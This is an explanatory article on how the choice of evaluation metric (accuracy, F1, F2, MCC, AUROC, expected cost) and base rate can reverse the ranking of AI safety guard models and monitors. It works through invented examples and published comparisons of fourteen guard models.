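# How the choice of metric decides which AI safety intervention looks best

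## From errors to scores: the numbers used to compare safety interventions

A safety intervention is anything a developer adds to an AI system to reduce the harm it can do. Three kinds are common in chatbots and in AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, so that the system can block the unsafe ones. A refusal method gets the main model itself to decline harmful requests, usually through extra training. A monitor scores how suspicious the model's activity is and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. The alarm might stop the task or send it to a human reviewer.

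Companies often use several at once. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that training a model to refuse does not yet hold up well enough against attackers, so Google DeepMind also checks the prompts that users send to its Gemini models. They describe a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the main model computes internally while processing a prompt. This one could equally be called a guard model, since it labels prompts. The boundary between guards and monitors is loose, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

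A safety intervention can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful item that gets through, as when a guard passes a request for bomb-making instructions, a model answers it, or a monitor fails to flag an agent copying out private data. A false alarm is a harmless item that the intervention stops or flags, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. People who compare interventions usually want a single number, so they need a formula that combines the two errors. There are many such formulas, and two reasonable ones can rank the same two interventions in opposite orders.

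### One guard model and 1,000 messages

Take an invented guard model, Guard A, and 1,000 invented messages, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. Guard A sorts them like this:

| | Guard A flags | Guard A passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 false alarms | 855 correct passes | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The four cells are called true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The standard metrics are all calculated from these counts. In the formulas, P stands for precision and R for recall.

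| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Guard A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all messages that the guard sorts correctly | (hits + correct passes) / all messages | 935 / 1,000 = 93.5% |
| Precision | share of flagged messages that are harmful | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| Recall, or true positive rate | share of harmful messages that the guard flags | hits / (hits + misses) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
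| False positive rate (FPR) | share of harmless messages that the guard flags | false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes) | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2PR / (P + R) | 0.71 |
| F2 | the same, with more weight on recall | 5PR / (4P + R) | 0.76 |

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false alarms. Guard A flags only 5% of harmless messages, yet 36% of its flags are wrong because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones nine to one.

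F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which stays close to the lower of the two. A guard with perfect precision and 10% recall has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. F1 and F2 are the F-beta score, (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), with β set to 1 and 2. In terms of counts, F1 is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), so misses and false alarms count equally. F2 is 5 × hits / (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms), so a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm.

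Researchers have not agreed on a headline metric. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them. This is a little odd, because accuracy has a well-known weakness. Google's introductory machine-learning course points out that when 1% of items are positive, a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate and useless. On the 1,000 messages above, a guard that flags nothing is 90% accurate. *Detector Quality Metrics*, part of the documentation for garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, ranks the tool's detectors by F1 because high recall alone can come with too many false positives, and high precision alone with too many missed failures. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard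 Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) ranks 14 guard models by recall, on the grounds that a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

### Scores, thresholds and curves

Guard A's 80 hits and 45 false alarms depend partly on the threshold its operator chose. Most guards and monitors output a score, and the system flags any item that scores above the threshold. For example, if the score from Kramár and colleagues' probe is above the threshold, the system can run a safety measure instead of simply continuing with the reply.

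Guard models built on language models usually output a word, "safe" or "unsafe", without a score. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guard model adapted to a local language setting, describes using the probability that the model assigns to its first output token as the score. Without a score, there is only one decision per message and no threshold to adjust. This was true of the prompted Gemini classifiers that Kramár and colleagues compared with their probes. It is also normally true of refusal methods, since the model either declines a request or doesn't.

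Suppose that Guard A does give scores, and that the 45 false alarms came from a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds give other results on the same 1,000 messages:

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 9 | 40% | 1% | 82% | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 18 | 60% | 2% | 77% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 180 | 90% | 20% | 33% | 0.49 |
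| 0.1 | 95 | 450 | 95% | 50% | 17% | 0.29 |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of recall and false positive rate that one threshold produces. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also stops more harmless ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every threshold, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that for a given dataset the two curves contain the same two-by-two tables, except where recall is zero.

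AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Pairing each of the 100 harmful messages with each of the 900 harmless ones gives 90,000 pairs. If Guard A gives only six different scores, one for each step in the table, the harmful message scores higher in 82,845 of those pairs, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.92. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1.

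The area under the precision-recall curve is a similar summary, and *TWGuard* includes it because it does not depend on any one threshold. For Guard A it is about 0.66 when each precision is weighted by the recall gained at that step, though the figure depends somewhat on the method. Davis and Goadrich warn that joining the points with straight lines, which is fine for a ROC curve, overstates the area under a precision-recall curve. In an extreme example they give, the result was 0.50 instead of the correct 0.031.

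But nobody can run a system at all thresholds at once. As Gao (2026) writes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an operator "does not deploy an AUROC". Much of the area also comes from thresholds that no operator would tolerate. An alternative is recall at a fixed false positive rate. The evaluator sets a limit on false alarms, finds the threshold that catches the most harmful items within that limit, and reports the recall there. A recall figure is close to meaningless without its false positive rate, because the same guard can have very different recall at different rates. Guard A has 40% recall at a 1% false positive rate and 80% at 5%. Real guards can vary even more. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a guard model that the researchers had not fine-tuned caught none of 105 requests at a 0.1% false positive rate, 24% at 1% and 68% at 10%.

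Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the rule for choosing it uses a metric too. In *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, the developers chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false positive rate of at most 1%. They call the 1% limit a deployment choice. Operators report that above roughly that rate, users tire of alerts and start to ignore or bypass the detector. The same rule would raise Guard A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 and halve its recall. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of false positive and false negative rates, with the heaviest weight on false positives for ordinary traffic unrelated to hacking. The threshold can also change a system's grade. Under garak's published F1 bands, Guard A would be "poor" at 0.1, "good" at 0.5 and "moderate" at 0.9.

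### Base rate, cost ratio and attack success rate

The base rate is the share of items that are harmful, which is 10% in the example. Precision and the F-scores change with the base rate even when the guard stays the same. The cost ratio is the number of false alarms that someone considers as bad as one miss. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that get a harmful answer, so lower is better.

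Base rate and cost ratio together give the expected cost, which is the average harm per item from both kinds of error. Write b for the base rate and k for the cost ratio, and count one false alarm as one unit of harm:

Expected cost = k × b(1 − R) + (1 − b)FPR

If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, Guard A's 20 misses and 45 false alarms are together as bad as 245 false alarms. Over 1,000 messages, that is an expected cost of 0.245 per message. If the two errors are equally bad, the expected cost is 0.065, the share of messages that Guard A gets wrong. Flores and colleagues make the general point that ranking by accuracy amounts to ranking by expected cost with both errors weighted equally. Anyone who reports accuracy has in effect chosen that weighting, probably without meaning to.

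### When the choice of metric cannot change the winner

Two more invented guards, B and C, check the same 1,000 messages. Guard B catches more harmful messages than Guard A but also raises more false alarms. Guard C misses fewer harmful messages than Guard A and raises fewer false alarms.

| | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% | 4% |
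| Accuracy | 93.5% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Precision | 64% | 50% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| F2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Expected cost at a cost ratio of 10 | 0.245 | 0.190 | 0.186 |

Guard C beats Guard A in every row. Guard A beats Guard B on accuracy, precision and F1, but B does better on recall, F2 and expected cost.

If two interventions are each measured at one operating point and at the same base rate, the one with higher recall and a lower false positive rate has better accuracy, precision, F1 and expected cost. These metrics can rank the two differently only when one intervention makes fewer misses and the other makes fewer false alarms.

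F1 is the least obvious case, so it is worth working through. Per message, a guard produces bR hits and (1 − b)FPR false alarms. Precision is therefore bR / (bR + (1 − b)FPR), which is how Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, write it. Putting this into the formula for F1 and simplifying gives:

F1 = 2bR / (b(1 + R) + (1 − b)FPR)

F1 can be written as 2b / (b + (b + (1 − b)FPR) / R). A higher recall (R) shrinks the denominator and raises F1, and a higher false positive rate (FPR) does the reverse. Accuracy is bR + (1 − b)(1 − FPR), so it also rises with recall and falls with the false positive rate. Expected cost does the opposite, whatever the cost ratio. Precision depends on the two rates only through FPR / R, so it rises when recall rises and the false positive rate falls.

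When one guard has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms, there is always some metric that favours each guard. If a miss counts as much as k false alarms, Guard A's weighted error total over the 1,000 messages is 20k + 45 and Guard B's is 10k + 90, so A's total is lower when k is below 4.5 and B's is lower when k is above 4.5.

*Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (Natarajan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2015) states the condition for metrics in general. At a fixed base rate, higher recall together with a lower false positive rate must give a higher score. The whole F-beta family, balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless items that pass) and several less common metrics meet this condition. The paper also gives a score that fails it by awarding points for false positives, but nobody would use that score to pick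 a guard model. Metrics that meet the condition can still rank classifiers differently. *The Tile* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) studies an infinite family of scores that includes accuracy, precision, recall and every F-beta, and no two scores in its standardised version of the family rank all possible classifiers the same way.

Pairs like A and C occur in real comparisons. Harsh and colleagues tested their guard models on 79,331 prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe. DuoGuard had a recall of 63.6% and EthicalEye 60.3%. The published precision figures imply false positive rates of about 24% for DuoGuard and 36% for EthicalEye. DuoGuard therefore has lower rates of both errors, so it also scores higher on precision (76% against 67%), F1 (0.69 against 0.64) and accuracy (69% against 62%). The choice between these two models on this test set doesn't depend on which of these metrics is used.

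Readers can easily overlook the need for a shared base rate when the numbers come from different papers. Suppose one team tests Guard C on the 1,000 messages and reports an F1 of 0.77. Another team tests Guard A on a set that is half harmful, where its recall and false positive rate stay at 80% and 5%. Guard A's F1 there is 0.86, so it looks better than Guard C even though it is the worse guard. Guard B would score 0.90 on that balanced set, so changing only the base rate also reverses the F1 ranking of A and B, each of which does better than the other on one type of error. Brabec and colleagues demonstrate such reversals and note that people could exploit them by picking a convenient base rate.

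The rule also covers only the two operating points in the comparison. Davis and Goadrich proved a counterpart for whole curves. On the same data, one system's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. The system with the upper curve then has equal or higher AUROC, and equal or higher recall at any fixed false positive rate. If the curves cross, a system may have higher recall than the other at a false positive rate of 1% and lower recall at 10%.

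## Accuracy, precision, recall and F-scores: fourteen guard models and several winners

Harsh and colleagues ranked 14 open guard models by recall, with Qwen Guard first. On the same results, Nemotron Safety has the best F1 and accuracy, ShieldGemma has the best precision, and GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly flags the smallest share of safe prompts. The test set holds 43,393 unsafe prompts and 35,938 safe ones. Each model gave one label per prompt, so each has a single operating point.

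The paper reports recall, precision, F1, accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC, explained below). The false positive rates (FPR) and F2 scores in this table are calculated from those figures. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Model | Recall | Precision | FPR | F1 | F2 | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | **84.0%** | 68.8% | 46.0% | 0.756 | **0.804** | 70.4% | 0.400 |
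| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31.2% | **0.761** | 0.768 | **73.4%** | **0.462** |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33.2% | 0.734 | 0.736 | 70.7% | 0.407 |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 73.2% | 31.4% | 0.720 | 0.713 | 69.9% | 0.394 |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25.1% | 0.726 | 0.703 | 71.6% | 0.435 |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 77.2% | 23.8% | 0.715 | 0.685 | 71.0% | 0.427 |
| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24.1% | 0.693 | 0.658 | 69.2% | 0.395 |
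| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 67.1% | 35.8% | 0.635 | 0.616 | 62.1% | 0.244 |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 56.9% | 53.7% | 0.578 | 0.584 | 53.1% | 0.050 |
| GuardReasoner | 51.1% | 74.0% | 21.7% | 0.604 | 0.545 | 62.8% | 0.292 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | **82.2%** | 11.9% | 0.586 | 0.500 | 64.8% | 0.364 |
| Llama Guard | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11.0% | 0.468 | 0.377 | 58.6% | 0.264 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 80.7% | **7.2%** | 0.380 | 0.289 | 55.6% | 0.235 |
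| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10.1% | 0.254 | 0.186 | 49.4% | 0.084 |

A model's false positive rate follows from its recall, its precision and the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. Nemotron, for example, caught 77.25% of the 43,393 unsafe prompts, or about 33,500. Its precision was 74.93%, so these were about three quarters of the roughly 44,700 prompts it flagged. The other 11,200 were false alarms, or 31% of the safe prompts. The paper's ROC-AUC column provides a check, because with only one operating point per model, ROC-AUC is the average of recall and the share of safe prompts that pass. The false positive rates calculated from it match to within about a tenth of a percentage point, except for GuardReasoner's, which differs by 0.8 points.

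Qwen Guard ranks first on recall, which ignores false alarms, but its false positive rate is 46%. Compared with Nemotron, it catches about 2,900 more unsafe prompts and wrongly flags about 5,300 more safe ones, or 1.8 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. The rankings differ mostly because the metrics weight these two errors differently. Accuracy weights them equally, which puts Nemotron first and Qwen Guard fifth. On precision, Qwen Guard is eleventh.

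Slightly surprisingly, GPT-OSS Safeguard has lower precision than ShieldGemma even though it flags a smaller share of safe prompts (7% against 12%). This is because precision depends on the ratio of the false positive rate to recall, and ShieldGemma's recall is nearly twice as high.

Part of the ranking doesn't depend on the metric. Nemotron has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than WildGuard, MD-Judge, EthicalEye and PoliteGuard, so it beats those four on every metric in the table. Its lead over MD-Judge on false alarms is tiny, though.

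### What F1 assumes about the two errors

Accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight. F1 penalizes a miss more than a false alarm, though this is harder to see. When F1 is written in counts, both errors have the same weight in the denominator, but each miss also removes a hit from the numerator.

Write H for the number of harmful items, T for hits and A for false alarms. Misses are H − T, so

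F1 = 2T / (H + T + A)

Call the denominator D and the current score F. If one hit becomes a miss, F1 falls by about (2 − F) / D. If one correct pass becomes a false alarm, F1 falls by about F / D. Dividing the first by the second gives the implied cost ratio:

one miss = (2 − F) / F false alarms

The lower a guard model's F1, the more a miss reduces it relative to a false alarm. For Nemotron, whose F1 is 0.76, one miss lowers the score as much as 1.6 false alarms do. The figure is 2.4 for ShieldGemma, 4.3 for GPT-OSS Safeguard and 6.9 for MetaHateBERT.

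This also explains why Nemotron's top F1 score is only just ahead of Qwen Guard's. Compared with Nemotron, Qwen Guard raises 1.8 more false alarms for each miss it avoids, and around these scores F1 improves only if each avoided miss adds fewer than about 1.6 false alarms.

Because the ratio slides, the same change can raise one guard's F1 and lower another's. Suppose a developer adjusts a guard so that it catches 1,000 more unsafe prompts but raises 3,000 more false alarms. GPT-OSS Safeguard's F1 would rise from 0.380 to 0.388, while Nemotron's would fall from 0.761 to 0.749. The users and the harms are the same in both cases, and it is hard to see why the acceptable number of false alarms per extra catch should depend on how good the guard already is.

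F1's sliding ratio does not visibly distort this ranking. Counting every miss as 1.63 false alarms for all 14 models gives exactly the same order. The sliding ratio is a more serious problem for people who use F1 to tune a guard or to decide whether an update is an improvement.

The same ratio follows from a result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, by Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014). They proved that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the items it scores at 0.3 really are positive, then the threshold that maximizes F1 is F / 2, where F is the maximum F1. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as k false alarms should flag an item when its probability of being harmful is above 1 / (1 + k). Setting the two thresholds equal gives k = (2 − F) / F.

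Because F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5, so F1 can't represent an operator who minds a false alarm more than a miss. Under F1, the right decision about one item also depends on the other items in the batch, whereas ordinary cost-based decisions use a fixed threshold that depends only on the costs of the two errors. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If it has the highest probability in its batch, maximising F1 means flagging it. In a large batch where everything else is at 0.5, the best F1 is about two thirds, so the threshold is about one third and the same item isn't flagged.

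They also proved that a classifier that gives all items the same score, and so cannot distinguish between them, gets its best expected F1 by flagging everything. This matters in the 14-model test because more than half of the prompts are unsafe. A guard that flagged all 79,331 prompts would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 54.7% and an F1 of 0.707, which is higher than the F1 of eight of the 14 real models.

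### F-beta and the Matthews correlation

People who care more about misses usually raise beta. By the same derivation, F-beta implicitly counts one miss as much as (1 + β² − F) / F false alarms, where F is now the F-beta score. With F2, one miss counts as much as 5.2 false alarms for Qwen Guard and 16 for GPT-OSS Safeguard. Changing beta raises or lowers this ratio, but the ratio still depends on the quality of the guard.

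Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, proved that finding the classifier with the best F-beta amounts to minimising the total cost of errors at one particular pair of costs. Nobody knows those costs in advance, because they depend on the best achievable score. They propose training several classifiers with different costs and keeping the one with the highest F-beta. Anyone who already knows what the errors cost could use those costs directly instead of the F-score.

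F2 ranks the 14 models in the same order as recall. F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, puts Nemotron first at 0.754, Granite Guardian second at 0.750 and DynaGuard third at 0.748, while Qwen Guard falls to seventh. ShieldGemma, which has the highest precision, is only eighth. A guard that flags everything is useless, but it does even better under F2 than under F1 and would rank first on this test set, with 0.858 against 0.804 for the best of the 14 models.

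Changing beta can reorder a field more thoroughly than this. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which compares AI tools that review software code, ranks CodeRabbit eighth under F0.5 and first under F2. The rank correlation between those two orderings is only 0.27 (1 would mean identical orders), compared with 0.96 between F1 and F2. CodeRabbit's precision and recall are close together, so its score only falls from 0.54 under F0.5 to 0.51 under F2. It climbs because tools with much higher precision than recall lose more. Greptile's score, for example, drops from 0.61 to 0.41.

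The Matthews correlation coefficient takes a different approach. F1 ignores correct passes, and swapping which class counts as "positive" changes it. MCC uses all four cells of the two-by-two table and stays the same under that swap:

MCC = (hits × correct passes − false alarms × misses) / √((hits + false alarms)(hits + misses)(correct passes + false alarms)(correct passes + misses))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1. A guard that flags at random scores about 0. Evaluators conventionally also give 0 to a guard that flags everything, because the formula divides by zero in that case. This avoids the main flaw of F1 and F2, which can give such a guard a high score. MCC also separates guards that F1 rates almost equally. PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier, has an F1 of 0.578, close to ShieldGemma's 0.586, but its MCC is 0.05, compared with 0.36 for ShieldGemma.

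MCC has an implied cost ratio too, and for these models it slides in the opposite direction. Writing b for the base rate and q for the share of all prompts that the guard flags, the formula becomes

MCC = (recall − FPR) × √(b(1 − b) / (q(1 − q)))

Near Nemotron's results, one additional miss lowers MCC as much as 0.93 additional false alarms would. For GPT-OSS Safeguard, which flags few prompts, the figure is about 0.54 under MCC and 4.3 under F1. Nobody chose either weight, yet for a cautious guard F1 gives a miss about eight times as much weight relative to a false alarm as MCC does. MCC's ratio is close to one for the better models, which is presumably why MCC and accuracy rank the same top five in the same order: Nemotron, Granite Guardian, DynaGuard, WildGuard, Qwen Guard.

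### Qwen Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen Guard has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team that built the model, defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. A two-by-two table allows only two labels, so Harsh and colleagues counted controversial as unsafe. They also reported results with controversial counted as safe, so the two choices can be compared in full. Ranks are out of the 14 models.

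| Qwen Guard | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83.97% (1st) | 46.75% (10th) |
| Precision | 68.79% (11th) | 89.12% (1st) |
| False positive rate | 46.0% (13th) | 6.9% (1st) |
| F1 | 0.756 (2nd) | 0.613 (8th) |
| F2 | 0.804 (1st) | 0.517 (10th) |
| Accuracy | 70.4% (5th) | 67.8% (7th) |
| MCC | 0.400 (5th) | 0.439 (2nd) |

The model is the same in each column. Harsh and colleagues defend their choice partly by citing the 14-point gain in F1, but MCC would have supported the other choice.

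The counts behind the table show why the metrics disagree. Qwen Guard labeled roughly 30,200 prompts controversial. According to the test labels, about 16,150 of these (53%) were unsafe and about 14,050 were safe. In the whole test set, 55% of prompts are unsafe, so the controversial label carried almost no information here about whether a prompt was harmful. Flagging all the controversial prompts is close to flagging 30,200 prompts at random, which still raises recall and, because so many of the test prompts are unsafe, F1 too.

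The "controversial" label can still be useful, because other test sets draw the line between safe and unsafe elsewhere. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores under both conventions for seven sets of English prompts. On Aegis, which is strictly labelled, the 4-billion-parameter model scores 90.8 when controversial counts as unsafe and 76.3 when it counts as safe. On OpenAI's moderation set, which is labelled more permissively, the scores are 68.3 and 80.7, respectively.

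The Qwen Team then averaged the better of the two scores for each test set, as a note under the table explains. This gives the 4B model an average of 89.3, ahead of the rival guard PolyGuard-Qwen at 87.0. With either convention held fixed across all seven sets, the average is about 86, behind PolyGuard-Qwen. The other two sizes of the model also go from ahead to behind. Reporting both scores makes sense because an operator can pick the convention that suits their policy. But picking the better one for each test set requires knowing the correct labels, and PolyGuard-Qwen had only one setting.

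*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard model, lists the two conventions as separate rows in a comparison across languages. The 4B Qwen model averages 86.8 when "controversial" counts as safe and 79.6 when it counts as unsafe. ShieldGemma-9B averages 86.0, so the convention determines which of the two models scores higher.

### How much weight the 14-model ranking can bear

The labels depend partly on a threshold. All 35,938 safe prompts come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, as do 31,583 of the unsafe ones. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, had rated these texts, and Harsh and colleagues labelled a text unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. A "false alarm" on this test can therefore be a text that scored 0.49. The false positive rates of 30% or 40% may be a poor guide to how often these guards would block a nurse's question or a request for homework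 help.

The authors repeated the evaluation at five cut-offs and concluded that the rankings are stable. That is true of first place on recall, which Qwen Guard keeps throughout. It is not true of F1:

| Toxicity cut-off | Share of prompts labelled unsafe | Best F1 among the 14 models | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | Qwen Guard, 0.819 | 0.951 |
| 0.4 | 79.3% | Qwen Guard, 0.822 | 0.885 |
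| 0.5 | 54.7% | Nemotron Safety, 0.761 | 0.707 |
| 0.6 | 32.0% | DynaGuard, 0.618 | 0.485 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | Granite Guardian, 0.553 | 0.392 |

Four different models have the highest F1 score, depending on the cut-off. The paper justifies 0.5 as the cut-off where F1 peaks, but its figures for the top five models peak at 0.4. Moving the cut-off changes both the labels and the base rate, so the two effects can't be separated using the table.

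The other three datasets contain only unsafe prompts, so precision on them is 100% by construction. On RealToxicityPrompts alone, the only source with both safe and unsafe prompts, Nemotron and Qwen Guard still rank first and second on F1, but EthicalEye rises from eighth to third. Pooling the datasets also hides models' poor results on the small ones. Qwen Guard caught only 55% of the 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, while WildGuard caught all of them.

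A figure in the paper shows the four cells of the two-by-two table for each model, and its false alarm cells disagree with the printed metrics for every model except Qwen Guard. ShieldGemma's cells imply a false positive rate of 26%, but its printed precision and recall imply 12%. For GPT-OSS Safeguard, the cells imply 21% and the printed metrics imply 7%. If the figure were right, Qwen Guard would lead on F1 and accuracy as well as recall, and Nemotron would lead on precision.

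The printed metrics are probably correct. Precision, F1, accuracy, MCC and the ROC-AUC column are consistent with each other, apart from small differences for GuardReasoner, but the figure conflicts with them. All the numbers here therefore come from the printed metrics. Still, someone choosing between Nemotron and Qwen Guard should rerun the test before relying on a 0.004 gap in F1.

### Whether other comparisons also change winners

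Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, compared 23 guards and judge set-ups on model replies to nine kinds of attack. Three people labelled the replies by hand. CourtGuard, their own system, has language model agents argue over whether a reply breaks a written policy, and another agent then rules on it. These three systems each lead on something:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | FPR | F1 | F2 |
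|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0.919 | 0.899 | 0.901 | 6.9% | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| JailJudge, multi-agent, on Llama-3-70B | 0.885 | 0.919 | 0.786 | 4.8% | 0.847 | 0.809 |
| CourtGuard, one round, on GPT-OSS-20B | 0.918 | 0.857 | 0.957 | 10.9% | 0.904 | 0.935 |

GPT-OSS Safeguard ties for first place on accuracy with another version of JailJudge, while CourtGuard leads on recall, F1 and F2. The published rates imply that about 40% of the replies were harmful, in which case CourtGuard raises just over one extra false alarm for each miss it avoids relative to GPT-OSS Safeguard. Accuracy falls when that ratio exceeds one, but at this level of performance F1 falls only when it exceeds 1.2, so the two metrics rank the models differently. The margins are 0.001 in accuracy and 0.004 in F1, which are too small to mean much. It is much more useful to know that CourtGuard catches 96%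 of harmful replies and GPT-OSS Safeguard 90%, with false positive rates of 11% and 7% respectively.

GPT-OSS Safeguard's recall was also much higher in Suleymanov and colleagues' test (90%) than in Harsh and colleagues' 14-model test (25%). The model follows a policy that the user supplies, and Suleymanov and colleagues point out that their instructions to it followed the same taxonomy as the human labels. They also tested replies, whereas Harsh and colleagues tested prompts. Both figures measure recall, so the choice of metric can't explain the difference, and the test set can matter more than anything discussed so far.

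The best guard also often changes with the metric in a larger comparison. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran 19 guards on policy-based tests from areas such as finance, law and social media. In nine of the 12 columns of its main results, different guards have the best F1 and the best recall. In the three social media columns, LLM Guard leads on F1 and WildGuard leads on recall. In finance, Granite Guardian (3B) leads on both.

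*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ranks five general-purpose language models as content moderators on a set with about as many harmful items as harmless ones. The models rank in the same order on accuracy and on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Llama-3.1-8B is last on both but second on recall. It misses 7.7% of harmful items, against 7.5% for the leader, Gemma-2-9B, because it flags most items, including 85% of the harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B, which is fourth on both accuracy and macro-F1, flags 10% of harmless items and misses 54% of harmful ones. On a balanced test, accuracy and macro-F1 give similar weight to missing harmful items and flagging harmless ones, so their agreement adds very little support for the ranking.

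Many papers don't allow this kind of check. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports only F1 in its benchmark tables, where its guard averages 85.7 on public prompt sets and WildGuard 84.2. An F1 of 85 could mean 95% recall and 77% precision, or the reverse.

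## Base rates and the price of errors: ranking by expected cost

More than half of the prompts in the 14-model test were unsafe. In most real traffic the share is far smaller, so even a filter with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million messages are harmful, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 95 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 95 / 10,094, or 0.9%, so someone reviewing the flagged messages finds about one harmful message in every 106.

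Axelsson (1999) brought this argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be real. Recall matters much less, since cutting it from 100% to 70% at the 1-in-100,000 rate lowers precision from 67% to 58%. The traffic figures are assumptions, but for any rare event, the false alarm rate limits how useful the detector can be.

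A filter with low precision can still be useful. If each flag only triggers a second automatic check that takes little compute, 106 flags per catch may be well worth it, but if each flag locks someone's account, 106 is far too many. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to put a number on the harm from each kind of error.

### Putting a price on each error

The expected cost formula can give each error its own price:

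Expected cost = b × C(miss) × (1 − R) + (1 − b) × C(false alarm) × FPR

As before, b is the base rate and R is recall. The harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm can be measured in money, minutes of staff time or any other unit. Multiplying both by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so only their ratio, k, matters. The filter above avoids 95 misses and causes 9,999 false alarms, so it is worth running if a miss is at least about 105 times as bad as a false alarm.

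People easily get the costs of errors wrong by measuring them from different starting points. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a dataset of German loan applicants. Its published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid it, so the two refusals should have the same cost.

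A similar mistake with monitors is to overlook the review time that hits take. If a human reviews every flag, hits need review just as false alarms do. A miss causes harm but avoids a review, so its net cost is the harm minus the cost of one review. Flores and colleagues define their costs this way. The correction is trivial when the harm equals the cost of 100 reviews (k is 99 instead of 100) and large when it equals the cost of two (k is 1 instead of 2).

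The 1 / (1 + k) threshold follows from the same costs. If an item has probability p of being harmful, passing it has an expected cost of p × C(miss) and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), so flagging has the lower expected cost when p is above 1 / (1 + k). This threshold is 9% for a cost ratio of 10 and 1% for a cost ratio of 100. The rule needs calibrated scores, and a score that is calibrated on a test set usually stops being calibrated when the base rate changes. Elkan proved a formula that corrects for this, assuming that only the proportions of harmful and harmless items change and the items themselves stay the same. The formula multiplies the item's odds of being harmful by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones.

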